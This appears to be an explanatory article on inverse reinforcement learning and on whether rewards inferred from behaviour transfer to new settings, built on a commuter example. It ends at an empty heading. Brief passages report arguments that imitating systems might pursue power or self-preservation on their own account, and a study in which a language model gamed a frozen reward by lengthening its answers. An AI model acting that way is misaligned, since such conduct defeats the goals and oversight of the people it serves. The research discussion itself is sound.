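# Reward transfer in value learning: carrying preferences inferred from behaviour into new settings

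## Background: inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour. The preferences take the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action in each state, according to how good it is for the agent. A program that has inferred a reward function can search for actions that score well under it, even in settings where nobody has watched the agent act. Reward transfer means optimising, in one setting, a reward inferred in another. The transfer succeeds if the outcome is good by the true reward of the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour the program learned from.

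Several fields have worked on this idea. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the inverse problem for control engineering in 1964. Economists have long estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices, using what they call dynamic discrete choice models, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how close their mathematics has come to that of machine learning. AI safety researchers are interested because they worry about very capable systems. In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2020) writes that we would like such a system to share our core values, but these seem too complex to program explicitly, so the best hope may be a system that learns them. Researchers call this value learning, and human behaviour is an obvious thing to learn from.

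### A commuter as a Markov decision process

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). For a commuter who drives to work, the states are the situations she can be in: at the junction near her house, on the motorway in moving traffic, on the motorway in a jam, on the back road, or at the office. The actions are the turns she can take in each state. The dynamics, or transition law, written p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, if she turns onto the motorway, she might have an 80% chance of moving traffic and a 20% chance of a jam. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

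Her reward r(s, a) is, to begin with, a simple cost: minus one for every minute at the wheel. Her policy π(a | s) is the rule she drives by, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the trajectory earns a return:

G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Models of trips that end at a destination often omit discounting (γ = 1), as do the sums below.

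An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. To find it we can work backwards from the end of the trip, using a quantity called Q*, the return she can expect if she takes action a now and chooses perfectly ever after:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes in moving traffic and 50 in a jam, while the back road always takes 30. At the junction, Q* is −(0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50) = −26 for the motorway and −30 for the back road, so the motorway is four minutes faster on average.

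Real models have the same parts but many more states and actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and no further negative rewards accrue. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues at Google, 2023) uses a road graph with 200 million states.

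### Running the problem backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the input and output, as Arora and Doshi (2018) put it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner receives a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward and a set of recorded trajectories, and has to return the reward that best explains the trajectories. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal.

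One attraction of inferring a reward from behaviour is that nobody has to write it by hand. Jordan Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to list everything that matters on the road and give each item a weight, down to how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Recorded human driving already contains much of that information. Ng and Russell also held that the reward is the most transferable definition of a task, but that claim needs a separate argument.

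The learner rarely searches over all possible rewards. It commonly assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …, where each φ measures something about the state or action and each θ is an unknown weight. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, which covered road type, speed, number of lanes and the kind of turn. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes how a driver with those weights would behave, and compares the predicted feature counts with the counts in the recorded trips. If real drivers take fewer hard left turns than predicted, the algorithm lowers the weight on hard left turns. It repeats this process until the counts match. Only the absorbing state differs between destinations, so the algorithm can fit a single set of weights to trips with many destinations. More than one reward will usually fit the same trips,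 so an algorithm also needs a rule for choosing among them.

How to judge an inferred reward depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using it to imitate someone's behaviour and using it to understand their preferences. For someone who only wants a machine to imitate good driving, it matters little whether the inferred reward is the driver's real one, as long as it helps the machine imitate. Value learning aims to learn the driver's preferences, so it does matter whether the inferred reward is the real one.

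### Three models of how a reward turns into behaviour

Behaviour alone is not enough to infer a reward, so the learner has to assume a link between what the demonstrator wants and what they do. This assumption is the behavioural model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) writes it as a function from rewards to policies, so inferring a reward means inverting that function. Skalse and Abate say the most common models are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

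Under **optimality** the demonstrator only ever takes a best action:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max Q*(s, a′)

If our commuter takes the back road every morning even though the motorway is four minutes faster, her reward cannot be time alone. She must get something from the back road, perhaps quiet or scenery, that is worth at least four minutes to her. Her choices would look the same if it were worth forty.

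**Boltzmann rationality** lets her err, and makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this model to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They combined it with prior knowledge to get a probability distribution over rewards, whereas earlier methods had returned a single best guess.

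The preference inferred from a given set of choices depends heavily on β, which sets how reliably the commuter is assumed to pick the better road. Suppose she takes the back road on 73 mornings out of 100, and let b be the value she puts on its quiet, in minutes. Odds of 73 to 27 are close to e to 1, so the Boltzmann formula requires β(b − 4) ≈ 1. If β is 0.25, b is about eight minutes, and if β is 1, it is about five. Strict optimality can explain her using both roads only if they are exactly tied, which makes b four.

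**Maximum causal entropy** also yields noisy choices, but the noise enters differently. Entropy, H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how spread out the choice in a state is: zero if she always does the same thing, and highest if she picks evenly among her options. The model treats the demonstrator as maximising expected reward plus an entropy bonus of weight α:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

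The entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This is useful because people often deviate from the optimum in complex tasks, though few choose their road for the sake of randomness. There is also a statistical reason for the bonus, because many policies can match the demonstrator's average feature counts, and the one with the highest entropy adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

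The word "causal" means that each action depends only on what has happened so far, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) puts it. The bonus counts the commuter's own unpredictability but not the traffic's. Without this restriction, Gleave and Toyer note, the model would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

The policy that maximises this objective looks a good deal like the Boltzmann formula:

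π(a | s) = exp( (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)) / α )

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp( Q_soft(s, a) / α )

Q* gives the value of an action if the demonstrator chooses perfectly from the next step on, so a Boltzmann driver makes mistakes now but plans as if she will never make another. Q_soft includes the randomness of her later choices through V_soft, a softened maximum that rises with the number of good options a state leaves open.

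Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road. The other two share a first road and fork later. The Boltzmann driver sees two equally good first moves, and therefore takes the separate road half the time and each branch of the fork a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy, the shared road gains log 2 in value because two good routes lie behind it (with α = 1). The driver takes it with probability two thirds, and each of the three routes ends up with one third. (Their 2008 model used the entropy of whole paths. With deterministic roads like these it agrees with the causal version.)

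Rawat and Rust note that econometricians derive the same soft formulas without assuming any mistakes. They instead assume that the driver always picks the road that is best for her, but that her reward includes a part that varies from day to day and that the observer cannot see, such as a parcel to drop off on the way. If these hidden parts are independent from one day to the next and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), her choices have exactly the probabilities above. The same formula therefore applies whether the 27 mornings on the motorway were slips or mornings when the motorway really was better for her.

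### Narrow and ambitious value learning

"Learning what people want" can mean quite different things. Paul Christiano described the two ends of the range in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital.

Narrow value learning tries to learn the subgoals someone is currently pursuing. For example, the system learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix one bug without introducing others. It does not try wildly different short-term plans to serve the user's deeper aims. Where the user's preferences are vague or inconsistent, the system only needs to do at least as well as a person would and make improvements that people would reliably recognise as improvements. A route planner that has learned how local drivers trade time against hills is an example of narrow value learning.

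Ambitious value learning tries to infer preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough for a far more capable system to optimise them. In Christiano's illustration, such a system could keep pursuing someone's goals if that person died tomorrow, and could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want if humanity disappeared. It might choose subgoals its user would never have chosen, because they serve what the user really wants. This requires much more of the inferred reward, which has to be right about matters on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. Christiano doubts that a single notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases.

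Christiano nonetheless thinks the narrow approach could achieve more than it first appears to. People have fairly clear instrumental goals, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy. A system might use all its ability to pursue those goals without ever working out what its users ultimately value.

### Three ways for a setting to be new

An inferred reward is always used in a setting at least slightly different from the one where the behaviour was observed. The mildest case is a new destination on a familiar map. Larger differences are of three kinds, and each requires different things of the reward.

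**Changed dynamics.** The council closes a bridge, or roadworks raise the chance of a motorway jam from 20% to 60%. The commuter knows every state, and only the probabilities linking actions to next states have changed. Arora and Doshi give the example of a change in transition noise. The learner keeps its inferred reward and plans again with the new probabilities. At 60%, the motorway takes 38 minutes on average and the back road still takes 30. The reward has to compare familiar states correctly in a new arrangement.

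**Unfamiliar outcomes.** Suppose the town now opens a ferry, or the commuter gets a car that drives itself while she sleeps. She has never been in these states or had the chance to choose or refuse them. Arora and Doshi expect that a learned reward would only need extending to the additional states, at least where the two settings differ mildly. We may be able to infer something about how she would value the ferry from her past driving, if the features that mattered on the road (time, quiet, scenery) also describe a boat. We may be able to infer very little about how she would value sleeping while the car drives. In more ambitious forms of value learning, the unfamiliar outcomes include technologies that nobody foresees and questions such as which kinds of creatures we should care about.

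Even if the roads and traffic stay the same, a stronger optimiser may be choosing the route. The commuter compares the two or three routes she knows, while a planner can compare every route on the map, and one with access to the traffic lights has actions that she never had. Christiano expects a sufficiently clever machine to make significantly better long-term plans than humans do, and to do tasks in ways people would never think of. The reward then has to rank plans that the demonstrator never considered, and the planner will pick whichever of them scores highest.

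In practice these often occur together. New dynamics can open a path to places nobody has been, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find that path.

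## Why infer an objective instead of copying behaviour

The simplest way to learn from a demonstrator is to copy what they do. Behaviour cloning does this with ordinary supervised learning, fitting a policy that makes the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible in the states where they took them. Cloning needs no model of the environment and no planning. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually needs both, so the extra work has to be justified.

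One reason, given by Ng and Russell and quoted in The Gradient, is that a task's reward, rather than a policy for carrying it out, is its "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition". The Pittsburgh study supports the claim about succinctness. It uses the same 22 weights whatever the destination, while a policy written out as a table would need 300,000 entries for each destination.

The claims about robustness and transfer go back to an argument that Russell made in 1998. As Arora and Doshi retell it, even a slight change in the environment will probably make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The same change leaves the reward as it was. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976. He warned that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so the old rules are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy.

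Russell later made the idea part of a proposal for AI safety. In lecture slides on what he calls provably beneficial AI, he lists three principles: the robot's goal is to satisfy human preferences, the robot is uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour provides evidence about them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) illustrates the alternative he wants to avoid. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh described getting stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag, because its programmers had told it to avoid moving objects. Russell's machine would learn from people what matters on the road. But it will also face choices it has never seen anyone make, so the proposal depends on inferred preferences transferring to new situations.

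### A closed bridge

Suppose the commuter's back road crosses a river. She has gone straight on at the last junction before the bridge on 49 mornings out of 50, and once turned left to take a loop through the town. From the junction, the drive to the office takes 10 minutes over the bridge and 20 by the loop. Then the council puts a barrier across the bridge. Going straight on now takes a minute and leaves the car at the same junction.

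A clone that always takes her most common action drives into the barrier, and does so again every minute after that. A clone that picks actions in the recorded proportions gets away eventually, after an average of 49 failed attempts. IRL, given the same records, returns a reward of minus one for each minute until she reaches the office. A planner with that reward and an up-to-date map recalculates the value of each action at the junction:

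Q*(straight on) = −1 − 20 = −21

Q*(left) = −20

It turns left at once, and nobody has had to learn anything new about the commuter.

The planner does need information that the bridge is closed and a map that includes the loop. A clone could not use that information, because nothing in the records connects a barrier with turning left. If the records included enough mornings with closed roads, though, a clone could learn to take detours too. Inferring a reward therefore has the largest advantage over cloning when the demonstrations cover a narrow range of conditions.

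According to *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), imitation can be good enough in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but IRL becomes crucial when the target environment has a different transition law or discount factor.

The introduction to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cloned policy as tied to its training dynamics, but says only that a reward can "in principle" transfer. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that cloning kept up in a simulated recommender system while the environment stayed the same, but fell behind as the new environment diverged from the old.

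When the environment stays the same, even IRL can produce a good policy without recovering the true reward. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never recover the expert's unknown reward, but its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under that reward.

### Errors that compound

A clone can also go wrong on unchanged roads. One wrong turn puts it on a street the demonstrator never drove, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, restate a 2011 theorem on how these mistakes accumulate. If a clone errs at rate ε in the states the demonstrator visited, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. For a 1% error rate and 100 decisions,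 T²ε is 100, so the bound allows a mistake at every step. If an expert can also supply the right action in the states the learner itself reaches, the bound grows with Tε, which here is 1.

The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites the quadratic growth to support the claim that cloning generalises worse than IRL. But the improvement in the theorem comes from letting the learner practise in the environment with an expert available, and it involves no reward. Compounding errors are therefore a better reason to let a learner practise than to infer an objective.

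### Different bodies and different actions

Copying also requires that the copier can do what the demonstrator did. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans point out that humans and AI systems can take very different actions, and that a software agent would never perform most of the actions in videos and books. The gap can be wide even when the task is similar, and they doubt that the policies of 1930s drivers could easily be used to improve a 2016 self-driving car.

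A travel app can't use a record of how the commuter steers her car to decide whether to buy her a train ticket, but it can use how she trades time against quiet to compare the train with both of her roads. Arora and Doshi describe an early success with inferred rewards, in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights. They then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

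Steinhardt and Evans warn that much human behaviour is harder to use as data than this argument suggests. A video of two pilots in a cockpit, for example, does not come with a list of actions or known dynamics, and an important action may be a nod or a slight nudge of the controls. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, somebody has to decide whether the blow is evidence of his values. The algorithm cannot learn the answer from the video because it never observes the mental processes that led to the blow.

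### Doing better than the demonstrator

For very capable systems, the main attraction of inferring a reward is that a machine could use it to do better than the people it learned from, which an accurate copy of their behaviour could not do. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model of a person would take us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

The commuter who took the back road on 73 mornings out of 100 illustrates the improvement. With β at 0.25, her choices implied that the quiet was worth about eight minutes to her, which makes the back road better by the equivalent of four minutes. A clone would copy her 27 mornings on the motorway, while a planner would take the back road every time and gain her the equivalent of 108 minutes over the 100 mornings.

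All of that gain comes from treating the 27 mornings as mistakes. If she had a parcel to drop off on those days, the planner makes her worse off whenever it overrules her. Similarly, a planner that sends her down a route she has never tried assumes that she did not know about it, when she may have known and disliked it. This is why Christiano says that any advantage over copying has to come from an explicit model of the person's mistakes or limits, which more accurate prediction of her behaviour does not provide.

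### What the argument assumes

The case for inferring an objective assumes that the demonstrator has one stable reward, that their behaviour reveals it, and that it still means the same thing in the new setting. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold.

**The reward may not be stable.** The post *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* gives the example of Garry Kasparov, who wants to win when he plays a new algorithm in public for $700,000, but presumably does not play his strongest chess against his young daughter for Monopoly money. A reward inferred perfectly from the public match would be the wrong one for the game at home. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) write in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on route choice, that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than a particular city's opportunities, congestion or sensor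 faults. They find little evidence so far on transfer between road networks. One study they cover predicted Shanghai taxi routes to destinations left out of training, but they do not accept this as proof that the reward would hold in another city.

Behaviour may not reveal the reward. Tran, Bui and Mai list six reasons why a driver might avoid a toll road: the price, a deadline at a child's school, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion that other drivers cause. A flexible enough reward can fit behaviour caused by all six. It would then predict today's traffic well but mislead a council that wanted to know the effect of halving the toll.

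**The reward may lose its meaning.** Suppose the commuter loses one unit of reward for every minute at the wheel, and IRL recovers this exactly. In a self-driving car nobody is at the wheel, so a three-hour trip to the office loses no reward. Minutes at the wheel stood in for tiredness, boredom and lateness, but they no longer indicate any of these. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a related error, in which a reward mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. In the paper's simple example, optimising a reward with even a slight mixture leads to very poor results by the true reward.

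### Language models and the case for copying

Language models are the strongest case for copying behaviour. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in mostly human text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of good example answers. Sun and van der Schaar class both steps as behaviour cloning, and note that with enough data and computing power, models trained this way can handle complex tasks they have seen no examples of. Neither step involves inferring an explicit reward from behaviour.

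Part of the explanation is that the demonstrations are so varied. Human text includes many examples of people meeting obstacles, such as closed bridges, and working out how to get round them. The dynamics are also unusually favourable. Sun and van der Schaar describe the state as the text so far, an action as a token, and the next state as the old text with the token added. An unfamiliar prompt therefore changes the starting state but not the transition rule. The rule can change when a model acts through other software or in the physical world, where the same action can have different consequences in different settings.

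Sun and van der Schaar still see three uses for explicit rewards. Rewards can be learned from choices between two answers, which people find easier than writing an ideal answer. In mathematics, fine-tuning on worked examples often fails to produce reasoning that generalises, while a model that searches for high-reward solutions can pick up habits such as correcting itself. A reward can also filter a model's answers during use. Only some of this supports inferring rewards from behaviour. A mathematical reward may just be a rule that checks the final answer, and a choice between two answers is a judgement given on request. Sun and van der Schaar count learning from such choices as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which makes their category much wider than learning from observed behaviour.

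#### Whose goals the machine pursues

In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell objects to imitation, arguing that a system trained to imitate goal-driven people will probably acquire similar goals and pursue them "on their own account" instead of helping people achieve theirs. For example, a machine that copies a person's desire for coffee would try to get coffee for itself, while one that infers the desire can make coffee for that person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that human text contains malice and the drive for power and self-preservation, which would matter more in a system more capable than the people it learned from.

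In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. They also argue that because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, a system that imitates humans very likely would not either. This argument is more reassuring about a close imitation than about a system that has human goals and far more than human power. Training on human text also does not guarantee human goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found that language models selected goals differently from humans in a learning task from cognitive science.

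#### Direct comparisons

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compares copying with reward inference on the same example answers, using two small language models. To infer a reward, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the examples from the model's own answers. The classifier used eight features, including length and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The more an answer resembled the examples, the higher its reward. The researchers refitted the classifier as the model changed. The table shows how often, excluding ties, a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

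| Model and examples | Copying only | Inferred reward only | Copying, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 examples | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen, 500 examples | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Qwen, 4,000 examples from another dataset | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |
| Gemma, 4,000 examples | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

Neither method is always better, and using both usually works best, so the examples seem to contain something that copying alone misses. For Gemma, however, copying and then maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores did even better, at 75.9%, without any inferred reward. The example answers came from other AI models, despite the paper's title, and the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about human preferences or new kinds of setting.

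When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting the classifier, the model that had first learned by copying began to write longer answers, which scored higher. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the classifier eventually rated its answers above the real examples, but its win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% with refitting. A reward carried into a setting with no demonstrations also has to stay frozen, because there is nothing to refit it against. Leaving length out of the features removed most of the problem (the win rate was 83.7% frozen and 84.6% refitted), but someone has to know which feature to leave out.

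The contrast between copying and inferring is also less sharp than it sounds. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL, and so learns a reward for each token implicitly. The soft formulas for maximum causal entropy show how a policy can contain a reward. Where each action leads to a single next state s′, as in text, they rearrange to:

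r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ V(s′)

Given a cloned policy π and almost any function V of the state, the formula returns a reward for which π is optimal. All these rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, but if an action starts leading to a different state, their optimal policies can differ.

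## Rewards that agree where behaviour was observed and disagree elsewhere

A reward function that assigns zero to every state and action fits any behaviour, because all policies then have the same return and are therefore optimal. Under this reward, our commuter would do equally well by driving to the office, circling the ring road all day or never leaving the junction near her house. Ng and Russell acknowledged in 2000 that behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) explains informally that there can be several different reasons for doing the same thing. More data does not help, because the rival rewards predict the same data.

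The all-zero reward is easy to dismiss, because under Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, a commuter who cared about nothing would pick her road at random and would be very unlikely to take the back road on 73 mornings out of 100. Rewards that differ only in scale do little harm, since doubling every number in a reward doesn't change the optimal policy in any environment. Trouble comes from rewards that explain the behaviour perfectly and produce sensible plans in the environment where it was observed, but produce bad plans when that environment changes.

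### Potential shaping

Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and add two terms to the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward here may depend on the state, the action and the next state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this change, known as potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to do so unless we know more about the environment.

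The potential works like a loan. With γ = 0.9, entering a state with a potential of 10 pays 9 at once. Leaving it costs 10 one step later, which discounting also turns into 9. Added up along a whole trajectory, the extra terms are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. (If a trajectory ends, its final state must have a potential of zero, because no later step subtracts it.) The returns of all trajectories from s₀ therefore shift by the same amount, and comparisons between them stay the same.

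Noisy behaviour does not reveal the shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), an earlier article with the same title as the thesis, shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s). Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those values, so a driver with the shaped reward makes the same mistakes at the same rates. The same is true under maximum causal entropy.

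In this form shaping would also be harmless in a new environment with the same discount factor. The cancellation depends only on which states actually follow one another, whatever their probabilities. The trouble starts when the learner stores its reward by state and action alone, as r(s, a). It then has to average the potential of the next state, and the average uses the old dynamics p:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

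If the dynamics change to q, the agent moves according to q but still collects a bonus calculated with p. Each step now leaves behind an amount that nothing cancels:

γ Σ [ p(s′ | s, a) − q(s′ | s, a) ] Φ(s′)

This is zero for any action that leads to the same places as before. For other actions, its size is limited only by the potential.

### A junction where the roads swap

A driver at a junction can press left, which leads Home, or right, which leads to the Shop. The trip ends one step after she arrives. Her true reward is 1 for being Home and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9.

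Let Φ be 1 at Home and 0 everywhere else. Under the shaped reward, pressing left gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and being Home gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Both rewards make left worth 0.9 and right worth 0, so an observer can't tell them apart, however many trips they see. Then the council swaps the roads, so left leads to the Shop and right leads Home.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for pressing left | 0 | 0.9 |
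| Paid for being Home | 1 | 0 |
| Value of left and right, old roads | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 and 0 |
| Value of left and right, swapped roads | 0 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0 |
| Planner's choice on swapped roads | right | left |
| True return of that choice | 0.9 | 0 |

The planner with the shaped reward has an accurate map, so it correctly predicts that turning left now leads to the Shop. It still turns left because its reward is for turning left.

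Other potentials do less damage. If Home has a potential of c, the reward is 0.9c for pressing left and 1 − c for being Home. After the swap, a planner turns the correct way when c is below one half and the wrong way when it is above. The recorded trips contain no information about c.

One reward that fits the behaviour is equivalent to a cloned policy. Under maximum causal entropy, we can set r(s, a) = α log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The soft value V_soft is then zero in every state, under any dynamics, so a planner that uses the soft formulas will reproduce the recorded choice probabilities wherever we put it.

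The planner turned left at the closed bridge because its reward was minus one per minute. From the commuter's 49 mornings straight on and one morning left, IRL could equally have returned the reward log π (taking α = 1), which is −0.02 for straight on and −3.9 for left. At γ = 0.9, driving into the barrier forever gives a total reward of −0.2, while turning left gives at most −3.9, so even a planner that makes no mistakes would stay at the barrier.

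Shaped rewards also arise in practice. According to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), IRL algorithms have difficulty telling the true reward from one shaped by the environment's dynamics. Shaping can even speed up learning in the original environment. At the junction, for example, the agent receives the shaped reward one step earlier. A learned reward may therefore look better than the true one until the dynamics change.

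### Moving reward from one outcome to another

A reward that depends on the next state can go wrong in another way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define S′-redistribution as any change to the reward that keeps its average over next states the same under the given dynamics:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′)

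The commuter's motorway is an example, if we treat each drive as a single step. With jams on 20% of mornings, it costs her 26 minutes on average. She has no decisions left to make once she is on the motorway, so her behaviour depends only on this average. Very different attitudes to jams produce the same one:

| Reward | Moving traffic | Jam | Average with 20% jams | Average with 60% jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
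| True | −20 | −50 | −26 | −38 |
| Moving traffic and jams equally bad | −26 | −26 | −26 | −26 |
| Jams cost nothing | −32.5 | 0 | −26 | −13 |

The back road is worth −30, so when jams occur 20% of the time, the motorway is the better choice under all three rewards. When roadworks raise the jam rate to 60%, a planner with the true reward switches to the back road, while a planner with either of the other two stays on the motorway.

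Outcomes that never happened have no weight in the average, so their reward can be anything. Before the roads swapped, pressing right never led Home. A learner that stores rewards by next state could give that outcome a reward of a million or minus a million and still fit every observed trip.

Skalse and colleagues prove how much freedom this leaves. Suppose we want the motorway to be worth some amount L when jams occur 60% of the time, while still fitting the old behaviour. If x is the reward for moving traffic and y the reward for a jam, we need:

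0.8x + 0.2y = −26

0.4x + 0.6y = L

These equations have a solution for every L. For example, the motorway is worth 0 when x is −39 and y is 26. Whenever an action's old and new probabilities differ, we can choose any average for it under the new dynamics and find a reward that gives that average and still fits the old behaviour. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the dynamics change in enough states, the learned reward is "essentially unconstrained" in the new environment.

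### What one environment can guarantee

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit the behaviour under each of the three standard behavioural models. Shaping and redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes to the reward that leave a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy unchanged. More rewards fit an optimal policy, because optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. We can choose a new value for every state and set the rewards so that the best actions reach it and the others fall short by any margin. This is why the commuter's taste for quiet could be worth anything from four minutes to forty.

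If the environment stays the same, this ambiguity is mostly harmless. All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy demonstrator rank policies there in the same order. The rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator share the same optimal policies, provided that she sometimes takes each of her equally good options, but may rank other policies differently. Skalse and Abate show that if she always breaks ties the same way, the rewards that fit her behaviour can have different optimal policies.

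In their earlier paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate asked whether any of this still holds when the environment changes. They allowed every possible reward over states, actions and next states, and assumed that the learner has the right behavioural model and unlimited data from one environment. If the dynamics then change at all, none of the three models guarantees that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

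The result also covers models not yet proposed. For changed dynamics, the proof requires only that S′-redistribution does not affect the demonstrator's behaviour, which is true of anyone whose choices depend on expected returns. A more realistic model of human error would not by itself solve the problem.

The discount factor matters because the rewards added by shaping cancel out only at the discount factor used to construct them. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Suppose the true reward is 1 for making the stop and 0 otherwise. Shaping could change the reward to 91 for going to the stop and −100 for leaving it. An agent with γ = 0.9 values this at 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1, as before, and makes the stop. With γ = 0.99 the value is 91 − 0.99 × 100 = −8, so a planner goes straight to the destination. A mismatch like this is likely if we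 observe impatient people and then use their inferred reward to plan for the long term.

A new starting state does no harm if the learner knows how the demonstrator would behave in every state. An optimal policy gives the best action in each state, and moving the start only changes which states the agent visits. But recorded trips from an optimal demonstrator cover only the places she goes, and Skalse and colleagues show that the reward is nearly unconstrained elsewhere. If the commuter sets off from a friend's house across town, on streets she could have used but never has, her old trips may be of little use.

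### How far apart the fitting rewards can be

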